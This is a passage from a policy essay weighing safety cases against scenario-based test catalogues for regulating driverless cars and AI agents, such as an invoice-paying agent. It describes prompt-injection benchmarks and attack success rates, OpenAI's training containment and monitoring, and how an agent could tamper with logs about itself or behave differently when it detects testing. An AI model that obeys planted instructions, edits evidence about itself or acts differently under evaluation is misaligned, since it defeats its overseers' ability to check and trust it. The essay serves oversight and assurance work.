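OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its better attempts.) The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn described the guidelines in detail. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation must cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the model. The review then goes as follows:

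1. A colleague writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
2. The training team replies to it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security vulnerability, OpenAI must immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument's contents. A senior leader is accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews.

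Much of this resembles UL 4600. The dissenting report is a search for defeaters, and a new security hole, like a breached SPI, means that the argument no longer supports the activity. OpenAI's rule is stricter about the response, because the affected runs stop while the company repairs the argument.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. It was still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them.

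The dissenting report also depends on staff being able to criticise a run without risking their jobs. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at AISI and later co-led OpenAI's safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter written to the company's oversight bodies the following week, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating. If they are right that people are afraid, a procedure that relies on a colleague to find flaws has become weaker, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

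By November, several of the safeguards were in force. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers a model's progress from research to use by staff and then to public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

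OpenAI now runs frontier training without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation, and uses its strongest models to look for ways through them. It monitors everything these models produce during research and stops a job automatically if a model reaches the internet. Staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The halt takes effect in the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. It also works if the central control system fails. A limit like this is useful in a safety argument because it does not depend on what the model is trying to do. OpenAI similarly says it relies on isolation at this stage because researchers cannot yet count on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself.

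Westover doubts that safety cases will hold back a dangerous model in practice. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers will fall back on judgement while commercial pressure pushes them towards approval. This problem is serious for frontier training, but less so for an invoice agent if a payment system limits its worst mistakes and the agent cannot get around that system.

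### UL 4600's elements applied to an agent

Most of UL 4600's elements have a fairly natural counterpart for the invoice agent.

| UL 4600 element | Counterpart for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Assessed item | The model, its instructions, tools, passwords and stored notes, the monitor, and the staff who handle exceptions |
| Operational design domain | The mailboxes, suppliers, currencies and tools it may use, with a ceiling on payments |
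| Prompt elements | Problems the developer must consider, such as planted instructions, a tool that fails halfway, or an invoice that arrives twice |
| Safety performance indicator | Attempts to pay unapproved accounts, with a threshold of one per 10,000 invoices, tied to the claim that such attempts are rare |
| Lifecycle changes | A new model version, a new tool or an edit to the instructions |
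| Independent assessor | A reviewer from outside the team who can read the records and attack the agent |

The prompt elements transfer most easily. Someone would have to write a new list, but asking "Did you think of that?" is as useful for invoices as for roads. The indicator also works well, because the payment system, not the agent, counts the refused attempts.

The item being assessed is harder to define for an agent than for a car. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, describes an agentic system as a "changing arrangement of model, tools, data, authority, context, and human oversight". Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that if developers draw the system's boundary too tightly, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they cannot control. The invoice agent's owner faces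 both problems with the language model, because the owner cannot leave it out but another company runs it.

The operational design domain is also less settled. The owner of the invoice agent can enforce a domain through permissions, for example by removing shell access. For a general assistant on someone's laptop, the domain is roughly whatever the user asks for, plus whatever the assistant finds on the internet. Long worries more broadly that anyone applying these methods to a highly capable AI system soon runs into unsolved scientific questions about what such a system is. Narrowing an agent's powers makes those questions matter less, but it also makes the agent less useful.

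Frequent changes of model cause a more practical problem. Suppose the safety case claims that no more than one payment in 100,000 goes to the wrong account. About 300,000 payments without a mistake would support that claim with 95% confidence. At 10,000 payments a month, that takes two and a half years, and the supplier may well replace the model several times before then. UL 4600 already requires developers to consider the risks of each software update, but replacing the model could invalidate most of the evidence about the agent's behaviour. Evidence about the payment system would still apply, so developers have good reason to base as much of the argument as they can on permissions, and to repeat the attacks on those permissions whenever a more capable model arrives.

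An agent can also influence the evidence about itself. The driverless taxi might fail to log a pedestrian it did not detect, but it does not write the weekly safety report. A company could easily ask its invoice agent to summarise the week's exceptions or explain why an alert was a false alarm. The system under assessment may then be doing part of the assessment, as Dykstra notes. Even without deception, a language model's fluent explanation may not reflect what actually caused the action. An outsider could also plant a note telling the agent to record a fraudulent payment as approved. Some models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and OpenAI's guidelines require its training teams to track this.

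The obvious remedy is to collect evidence where the agent cannot alter it. Dykstra includes "decoupled evidence" among the design principles for such systems, and OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use. This is easy for payments, because the bank keeps its own statements, but harder for the agent that sent a supplier's file to a public conversion server. Unless the company separately records outgoing network traffic, the only trace may be in the computer's shell history, which the agent can edit.

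## The case for scenario catalogues

An outside tester who runs an agent through a fixed set of scenarios does not have to rely on the agent's own records. The tester can set up a dummy payment system, give the agent a batch of invoices and check where the money went. Carmakers and regulators have spent years working out how to test self-driving cars this way, and designers of agent catalogues can borrow much from them.

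### From a sentence to a test

Proving by test driving alone that a self-driving system is safe on motorways would take at least 6.62 billion kilometres, according to *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data to Enable Validation* (2022), and most of them would be uneventful. PEGASUS, a German project of carmakers, suppliers, research institutes and the economics ministry, looked for a method that needed less driving. It ended in June 2019, according to Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. The project's example system was a "highway chauffeur", which Form (2018) describes as driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h, following traffic through jams and changing lanes by itself.

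The PEGASUS method looks for the moments that matter, such as a close cut-in or the tail of a traffic jam, and varies them deliberately. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, define three levels of detail for doing this:

- A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car follows a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, on a curve". Experts can discuss it and think of others like it.
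- A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and gives each a range: the width of the lane, the radius of the curve, the positions of the two vehicles. It can also include how often each value occurs in real traffic, and conditions such as the truck being ahead of the car.
- A concrete scenario has one value for every variable. Only a concrete scenario can run as a test.

The ranges are continuous, so one logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones and testers have to sample. They can group values that the car should treat alike and test one from each group, test the ends of each range, or combine values systematically. PEGASUS also drew values at random from the distributions, as *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance* (2018) describes. PEGASUS ran ordinary scenarios in simulation and critical ones on a test track.

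The scenarios go into a database, which one PEGASUS partner filled from field trials, test drives and accident records, according to Zlocki (2019). The database sorts the contents of each scenario into six layers. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) lists them as the road's geometry, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes, moving objects and people, the weather, and digital information such as maps. The layers make some gaps easy to spot, such as a weather layer that contains only sunshine. But they would not necessarily have led anyone to the yellow raincoats that Koopman's team found by chance, since a catalogue could include plenty of rain and pedestrians without any of the pedestrians wearing yellow.

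Coverage measures are meant to quantify such gaps. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, applied theirs to more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, all taken from traffic recordings. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two types of measure. The first is the share of the operational design domain that the recorded scenarios cover, and the second is the share of the driving data that fits one of the catalogue's categories. The second is more useful for finding unknown hazards, because if 3% of the driving fits no category, someone should examine that 3%. De Gelder and colleagues reached 100% under certain conditions, but only for the situations in their data, and they left it to later research to determine whether the data are complete.

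According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), the last step of the PEGASUS method is a safety argument in which the developer compares the test evidence with claims set in advance. So even PEGASUS, the best-known catalogue project, required more than a list of passed tests.

### The 24 traffic scenarios of ISO 34502

ISO (2022) turned scenario testing into an international standard, ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard grew out of a joint effort by Japanese carmakers. The standard builds its scenarios from three groups of risk factors: sensor disturbances, such as reflections; the actions of other traffic; and conditions that make the car hard to control, such as strong wind.

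For motorway traffic, the standard combines three kinds of road (the main carriageway, a merge zone and an exit zone) with two things the tested car may be doing (keeping its lane or changing it) and four things another vehicle may do (cut in, cut out, speed up behind or slow down in front). That makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 scenarios. Filling in the table doesn't require recalling past accidents, and a reader can check that no combination is missing. Reimann and colleagues translated the scenarios into formal logic so that software could recognise them in driving logs. With an extension they added, the formulas detected nearly all the traffic disturbances in a set of recordings.

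ISO 34502 allows two kinds of pass criterion. A developer can set a maximum error rate, for example by requiring that the car misperceive an object less than once in a given number of hours. Or the developer can compare the car with a reference model of a competent and careful human driver, and require the car to avoid every accident that such a driver would avoid.

The standard covers only limited-access highways and leaves out misuse, the driver interface and cybersecurity. These limits help explain why the table is so small. Vehicles on these highways all travel in the same direction and can interact in only a few ways, which is much less true of a city street or a mailbox.

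### A worked example: the cut-in

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets the rules for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads without the driver's input. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, later raised to 130 km/h, and the treaty record (United Nations, 2020) lists 57 parties to it. Its general rule is that the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", a standard the regulation defines mathematically for some situations.

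Suppose the self-driving car is doing 100 km/h and a car in the next lane, doing a steady 64 km/h, moves in front of it. The gap is closing at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. The regulation takes the moment when the other car's front wheel is 30 cm over the lane marking, and calculates the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The self-driving car must avoid a crash if

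time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. This is a braking distance written as a time. A car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² uses up 0.35v + v²/12 metres before the two speeds match, and dividing that by v gives the formula. With v at 10 m/s the threshold is 1.18 seconds, so the car must avoid the crash whenever the gap is more than about 11.8 metres. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

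To help decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation also offers a model of a "competent and careful" human driver. The model reacts to a cut-in as follows:

1. It starts to notice when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. After another 0.75 seconds it begins to brake, provided the time to collision is under two seconds.
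4. Its braking takes 0.6 seconds to reach full force, about 7.6 m/s².

If the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the other car is 1.8 m wide and drifts sideways at 1 m/s, the model driver begins braking about 0.4 seconds after the wheel passes the 30 cm point. It then needs about 9.5 metres more to match speeds, for a total gap of about 13 metres. In this case, the rule therefore requires the software to perform slightly better than the model driver could.

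The approval authority chooses the exact values for the track test. It must vary the gap, the closing speed and the sideways speed, and use a motorcycle as well as a car where a suitable target exists. It must also include some difficult cut-ins and some in which no braking could prevent a crash. The pass criteria apply to any combination of values within the system's operating limits, so a manufacturer knows the rule in advance but not the particular cut-ins its car will face.

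The driver model has a serious flaw. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested it on 38 real near-crashes from an American driving study, replacing the human's braking in each recording with the model's. The model braked in 34 of the events, typically half a second later than the human had, and crashed in three, all of which involved the other car moving sideways quickly. Fast sideways movement matters because the model's delays are fixed. In the worked example, the model needs a gap of about 17 metres if the other car drifts at 2 m/s instead of 1 m/s. The regulation also offers a second, more cautious model, which did not crash in any of the events. It typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the humans, and once braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

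The choice of variables matters too. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compared the driver models on recorded manoeuvres and on simplified versions of them, and found that the simplification affected the results.

A bad benchmark in a regulation can have wider effects than a bad threshold in one company's safety case, because it can affect every car the regulation covers. But Olleja and colleagues could find the flaw because the model's numbers are in the regulation, while a company can keep its UL 4600 thresholds private.

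### What fixed tests do well

ISO recommends scenario methods for motorways because they assess safety in a "repeatable, objective and evidence-based manner". If two invoice agents process the same 500 invoices and one pays four fraudsters while the other pays none, a buyer can see a difference that two well-written safety cases might not reveal. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so testers have to run each case several times, but they can still repeat the whole test and compare the averages.

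A regulator can also check the result without following the developer's reasoning. ISO notes that the analysis behind a scenario catalogue depends very little on how the tested system works inside, and so suits regulatory use. To test a cut-in, an authority needs a track, a target car and a way to measure distance, but it doesn't need to understand the neural network. Reviewing a safety argument requires understanding both the system and the ways such arguments go wrong, and few people understand both. A company can also have a language model draft a fluent safety case in an afternoon, but fluent writing doesn't change the result of a test in which the agent sends money to the wrong account.

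Catalogues also preserve lessons. Once somebody has written up an incident in which an agent sent a supplier's bank details to a public file converter, every later agent can be tested on the same case. Software engineers call this a regression test, a test that checks whether an old fault has returned. Such tests are especially useful when the model supplier releases a new version, because a company can rerun a test suite overnight, while evidence from use can take years to rebuild. If each case costs 50 cents in computing, 600 cases cost $300.

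Scenario catalogues probably appeal to small firms mainly because they make the requirements clear in advance. A firm of five people that wants to sell an invoice agent can read a list of tests, run them and see how far the agent is from passing. Under a goal-based standard, the firm has to decide what to argue, how much evidence is enough and whom to hire as a reviewer, and it may learn only at the end that the reviewer disagrees. Large companies can handle this work and risk more easily, so requiring safety cases alone could keep small competitors out.

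The drawback of this certainty is that once a firm has passed the required tests, it has little reason to look further, as Penny and colleagues pointed out with their one-metre rail example.

### Test suites for agents

Researchers have published many safety test suites for agents, and some are close to what a regulator would need. In AgentDojo (2024), by Debenedetti and colleagues, agents carry out 97 ordinary tasks in simulated settings that include a bank and an office mailbox. Combining these tasks with planted instructions produces 629 attack cases. In AgentHarm (2025), by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, the threat is instead a user who asks the agent to do something harmful. OS-Harm (2025), by Kuntz and colleagues, tests agents that operate a whole desktop computer. It covers misuse, planted instructions and mistakes the agent makes unprompted.

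| Suite | Cases | How a case is scored |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 629 attacks on 97 tasks | Code checks whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted |
| AgentHarm | 110 harmful tasks, 440 with variants | A checklist for each task, with a language model grading some items |
| OS-Harm | 150 tasks | A language model reads the record of the run and judges it |

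Some of the scoring methods are more reliable than others. AgentDojo's code checks what happened in the simulated accounts, so it gives the same verdict whoever runs it. OS-Harm uses a judge because no simple check can tell whether, for example, an agent has deleted more than it should have. OS-Harm reports F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.79 for its judge against human annotators, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good enough for research, but a company that failed a certification test by a few points under such a judge could reasonably dispute the result.

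The scores published with these suites are now mostly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced all of those tested. In 2024, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best agents. OS-Harm found that leading models of early 2025 complied with many requests for deliberate misuse. The suites can still be used to test newer models.

Suites from 2026 cover a wider range of threats. *HINTBench* (2026) tests for failures that occur without any attack, as in the file-converter example. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests agents against people who adapt their approach during the conversation.

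The driving engineers' three levels work fairly well for AI agents too. "A supplier's invoice contains a planted instruction" is a functional scenario. To turn it into a logical scenario, a tester might allow ten wordings of the instruction, six languages, five hiding places, five amounts and four file formats. That gives 10 × 6 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 6,000 concrete scenarios. If that is too many to run, fewer than 100 well-chosen cases can include every pair of values at least once, which would catch a weakness that appears only with, say, Polish text in a scanned image.

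Wordings are the weak point of a scenario catalogue for agents. A car that copes with gaps of 12 and 14 metres will almost certainly cope with one of 13, because braking distance changes smoothly. Wordings have no similar pattern, and an agent may resist ten wordings of an instruction but obey an eleventh that looks much the same to a person. It is therefore harder to tell for agents than for cars how far test results apply beyond the cases tested.

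Pass criteria also need work. The equivalent of the careful driver would be a competent and careful accounts clerk, who spots most forged invoices but not all. To set the pass mark, somebody would have to give clerks the same invoices as the agent and count their mistakes. Olleja and colleagues' results are a good reason to do this before putting the clerk benchmark into a regulation.

### AIUC-1

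Companies can already buy certification for AI agents that is based partly on tests. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). An applicant first works with AIUC to fix gaps in its policies and software. AIUC then tests the agent for problems such as planted instructions, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and invented facts. Finally, an audit determines whether the agent meets the standard. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, announced in June that certified companies could display an AIUC-1 trustmark in its public registry. The British standards body BSI also offers the certification, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes it as combining adversarial testing with a structured audit.

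Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, says that the scheme involves thousands of test cases and requires the auditor to review the agent's code, configuration and logs. Sensiba earns money from these audits, so its praise deserves some caution, but both features go beyond what a published benchmark offers. AIUC-1 also tests the agent that the customer will get, while a benchmark usually tests a model in a simulated office.

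The scheme has two weaknesses as a model for regulation. The company that runs the tests also helps applicants close their gaps, so it has a reason to want them to pass. A buyer also learns less from a trustmark than from a score, because two agents with the same mark may have passed by very different margins.

### Can a catalogue keep up?

Critics of catalogues object that the list stands still while agents, users and attackers change. Supporters have three good replies.

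One argument for scenario catalogues is that they can grow. According to Sensiba, AIUC updates its standard every quarter and draws on real incidents. UL 4600 is revised much less often. Such updates work well for hazards that recur, but they don't protect the first victim of a new hazard, and they make scores from different quarters harder to compare.

Testers can also keep the cases secret. The authority that picks its own gaps and speeds for a cut-in test already does this, and a body that certifies agents could publish the rules and a few examples but hold back the rest. Developers then cannot train their agents on the hidden cases. But secrecy takes away some of the certainty that made the catalogue attractive to small firms, and it prevents outside researchers from checking the hidden cases for mistakes. The cases also gradually leak as more companies take the test. Nor does secrecy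 stop a model from detecting that it is being tested.

The third reply is to generate new variants. ISO 34502 has an annex on random testing within set constraints, which aims to find critical scenarios that nobody had identified. For agents, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) automates both scenario writing and evaluation. Variation matters most against attackers. In January 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute reported an experiment with AgentDojo in which the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent 11% of the time. New attacks written for that agent's model succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent. A certificate based on the 11% figure would have been badly misleading.

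Generated tests still tend to resemble the ones people have already thought of. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) found that a language model prompted for test cases mostly produces tests for obvious, well-anticipated failures. It also found that agent benchmarks had no systematic way to list the possible unsafe interactions or to measure how many of them a test set covers. A generator that varies the planted instruction in an invoice can produce a million cases without producing one that combines an unreadable attachment with a free file converter.

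De Gelder and colleagues' approach could partly remedy this. Suppose the invoice agent does 10,000 jobs in a month's trial on copies of real invoices, and software matches each job to the catalogue's categories. If 9,700 fit, someone can read the other 300, and a job in which the agent opened its shell and uploaded a file should be among them. The company would then have found the hazard before any supplier's bank details were at risk, provided the trial ran long enough for an unreadable attachment to appear.

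## The case for requiring both

If no unreadable attachment arrives during the trial month, the company learns nothing about the file converter. It could still prevent the leak by letting the agent's computer contact only servers on an approved list. A catalogue without this scenario gives the company no reason to do so, but a reviewer who asks where the agent can send files probably would. Supporters of requiring both methods think that tests from an outside body set a minimum standard that every agent must meet and anyone can check, while the safety case covers what the tests leave out.

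UL took roughly this view of its own standard. The Robot Report noted in 2020 that UL described a safety case as one part of assurance, to be used alongside test methods from standards bodies and regulators.

A simple floor is also easy to explain to the public. In a December 2024 survey by Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, 79% of US adults supported a "vision test" for driverless cars, to show that they detect people and vehicles as well as a human driver would. Human drivers take eye tests too, although good eyesight alone doesn't make someone a safe driver.

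A regulator could require the invoice agent to pass 300 set scenarios, including planted notes and duplicate invoices, without sending any money to an attacker. The company would also need a reviewed safety case covering the shell, outgoing files and anything else the scenarios miss. After release, it would have to report wrong payments and leaks within a few days. No agent regulator does this yet, but the rules for driverless vehicles come close.

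### The United Nations' multi-pillar method

Governments agree on common vehicle rules in a UN body called the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. Its rules for driverless vehicles took about ten years to write, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They draw on a "multi-pillar" method, in which each kind of evidence is meant to make up for weaknesses in the others:

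- Simulation can run thousands of versions of a scenario cheaply, but a simulated camera may see better than a real one.
- Track tests use the real vehicle, but only in a few chosen scenarios.
- Road tests expose the vehicle to traffic that nobody planned, though rare hazards may not turn up.
- An audit examines how the company manages safety, and assessors look for gaps in its safety case.
- In-service monitoring collects evidence about problems that the other four missed.

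The forum adopted two regulations on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 covers the same topics and is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

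Both regulations lean towards argument. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained to the forum in March that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible (UN News, 2026). Authorities may run their own confirmatory tests but don't have to. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, complained that the draft did not precisely define the scenarios for these tests.

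Even a small confirmatory test can be a useful check on the company's evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) includes a proposal from the engineering society SAE under which assessors could ask for more scenarios where they found gaps, and would use confirmatory tests to check the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing. Suppose the invoice agent's owner reports that one planted instruction in 200 succeeds. An authority that repeats 200 of the company's tests should see about one instruction succeed. If it sees six, the company's figure is almost certainly wrong for those tests, because if the figure were right, six or more would succeed in only about one in 1,800 such checks. The authority could then send the safety case back without measuring the true rate precisely.

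### The EU and Britain

The EU and Britain divide the work differently.

| Rules | Tests | What the company argues | Reports after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Simulation, track and road tests, mostly by the manufacturer; optional confirmatory tests | A safety case that the system can do the whole driving task without unreasonable risk | Prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on serious ones, and periodic reports on trends |
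| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Traffic scenarios for each permitted use, with tests by the authority | That the vehicle's safety concept and the company's safety management are sound | Safety-related events in service |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Detailed rules still to come | That the vehicle meets a statement of safety principles | Information for a yearly evaluation of the fleet's performance |

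The EU's rules are the closest of the three to a catalogue. According to the preamble of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to each use. The regulation also gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, and lets manufacturers argue for another measure. Nobody can check that target by testing before release, because supporting it with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or nearly three and a half years of non-stop driving by 1,000 vehicles. A numerical target therefore still needs an argument connecting it to the tests a company can feasibly run.

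The EU regulation is in force, and since 2022 it has mainly allowed driverless vehicles in small series, with a cap on registrations of each type. The Commission planned to adopt requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* (2026) reports that a March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), opened the way for one use, automated valet parking, to move beyond small series.

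UN Regulation 185 was still pending in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying treaty on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The global technical regulation needs no such waiting period, but it has no direct force in national law. According to the American road-safety regulator NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, but may decide not to adopt it.

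Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024 but has not yet settled most of the detail. The Act's benchmark is a careful and competent human driver, and the government consulted on ten draft safety principles until 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that officials will use the principles to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. Parts of the Act that provide for automated taxi and bus services have taken effect, but the government expects the full framework only in late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false or misleading safety information. This matters more for a safety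 argument than for a track test, because the company holds most of the evidence for the argument.

### A floor needs numbers

The UN rules require a vehicle to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, and Consumer Reports disagree about much else, but both objected that nobody had specified how to measure this. The Alliance asked for scenarios with objective pass criteria. It also pointed out that manufacturers must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many scenarios are enough, which leaves them with an "infinite test space".

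These objections weaken the idea that tests set a minimum standard anyone can check. UN Regulation 157 at least has a formula for cut-ins, though its driver model is flawed. If the newer rules leave both the scenarios and the pass marks to be settled case by case, the minimum standard will depend mostly on argument, as a safety case does. The forum is trying to make the rules more uniform in practice. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026), governments and industry began workshops on implementation in October, and a guidance document went to the forum's November session.

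Some newer cars use a single AI model for everything from perception to driving decisions. The same record shows that in October, Japan raised concerns that people can't easily see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce what it did or find the cause of an accident, and proposed considering special requirements. Agents built on language models present the same difficulties, so if these rules are copied for them, an assessor may have less evidence than when reviewing an older driving system made of separate parts.

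### Making UL 4600 usable by a regulator

American law makes it especially awkward to rely on safety cases alone. Federal vehicle safety standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether it complies, but UL 4600 has no pass marks and depends on an assessor's judgement. In *Adapting ANSI/UL 4600 Into A Self-Driving Regulatory Standard* (May 2025), Koopman aimed to make UL 4600 "objective and repeatable" enough for regulatory use.

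In a repeatable review, two assessors who read the same safety case should reach the same verdict. A regulator could try to achieve this in several ways, but each would make the standard less flexible.

The easiest approach is to check that the safety case answers every prompt on a fixed list. Two assessors would rarely disagree about whether it has a section on lightning, for example. But a bad answer might pass, as it could under UL 4600's first edition. Developers would also lose some of their freedom to set prompts aside, unless the regulator defined in advance what counts as a good enough reason for doing so.

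Fixed thresholds are a better check on quality, but they leave companies less flexibility. If a regulator required every camera to detect at least 99% of pedestrians, for example, a company could no longer argue that its other sensors make up for a weaker camera. A threshold for the whole system would leave more flexibility but be harder to test.

The regulator could instead let each company choose its own safety performance indicators and thresholds, then check objectively whether the company measured them and acted on breaches. This keeps most of the flexibility, but a company can choose thresholds it is sure to meet, so somebody still has to judge whether they are strict enough. For agents, a mixture looks most sensible, with fixed limits for a few outcomes that matter in any design, such as payments to unapproved accounts, and the company's own indicators for the rest.

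The Alliance for Automotive Innovation suggests avoiding the legal problem by keeping the safety case out of vehicle safety standards. The standards would contain performance tests, and a separate procedural regulation would require the safety case. This is a neat way of requiring both, but the alliance also wants officials to audit the documents instead of approving them before release, and to let companies use their own staff as independent reviewers. Consumer Reports warns that without meaningful independent evaluation a safety case risks becoming a "documentation exercise", and says that submitting one should never excuse a manufacturer from the existing safety standards.

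The American regulator is updating its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases. It is taking comments until July 2027. But according to UL Standards & Engagement, a bill in Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require manufacturers of driverless trucks to have a safety case showing that the trucks are at least as safe as trucks without automated driving.

### What AI laws require so far

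Rules for AI resemble the argument half of this approach more than the test half. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to developers of the most capable models. The chapter requires them to evaluate their models but sets no common list of tests with pass marks. Before release, they must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. In a safety case, those conditions would be potential defeaters. Developers must also report serious incidents, with deadlines for the first report ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

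California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less justification. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They choose their own tests and thresholds. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

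Neither set of rules puts the main burden on the company that connects a model to its mailbox and payment system. California's SB 813 could apply more widely. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and most Californian laws take effect the following January. CIO Dive reported that it establishes how independent organisations can assess both AI models and AI systems for compliance with state law, and that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

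The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes a bill that provided for two kinds of audit, one of compliance with state law and the other of a system against an "advanced safety standard". Such a standard could in principle contain a scenario catalogue, a required safety case, or both. A regime that required both would need auditors, though it is slightly odd to create the profession before settling what its members should check.

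### The costs of a combined regime

One objection to requiring both is that companies would pay twice. Running 600 test cases might cost a five-person firm $300, as in the earlier example. An outside review that takes ten days at $1,200 a day would cost $12,000, or $36,000 a year if the firm changes its model three times and gets a full review each time. The carmakers' alliance also says that heavy documentation can discourage companies from improving their products, because every change means more paperwork, and that confirmatory tests may duplicate work the manufacturer has already done. The alliance has a reason to stress these costs because its members would bear them, though it still supported adopting the UN regulation.

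Much of the cost depends on how often the whole argument has to be reviewed. If the firm bases its safety case on the agent's permissions, most of the argument still holds when the model changes. One full review and two follow-ups of two days each would cost $16,800 a year instead of $36,000. A regulator could also require only the tests, and not a safety case, for agents that can only draft emails or prepare payments for a person to approve. The alliance itself asks for validation requirements scaled to risk.

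The shortage of reviewers is harder to fix. In the alliance's view, no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the UN rules. Far more companies deploy agents than build driverless cars, so a rule covering every deployer would quickly produce either long queues or superficial reviews.

A subtler worry is that companies would neglect the safety case in favour of the tests. A company can advertise a score of 98%, but few customers will read its safety case. Managers with one more engineer to assign will be tempted to use them to raise the score. The safety case may then shrink to a commentary on the test results, leaving the company much like the owner of the one-metre rail described by Penny and colleagues. The argument can also displace the tests. Consumer Reports worries about regulators accepting broad claims of "overall safety" in place of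 compliance with specific standards.

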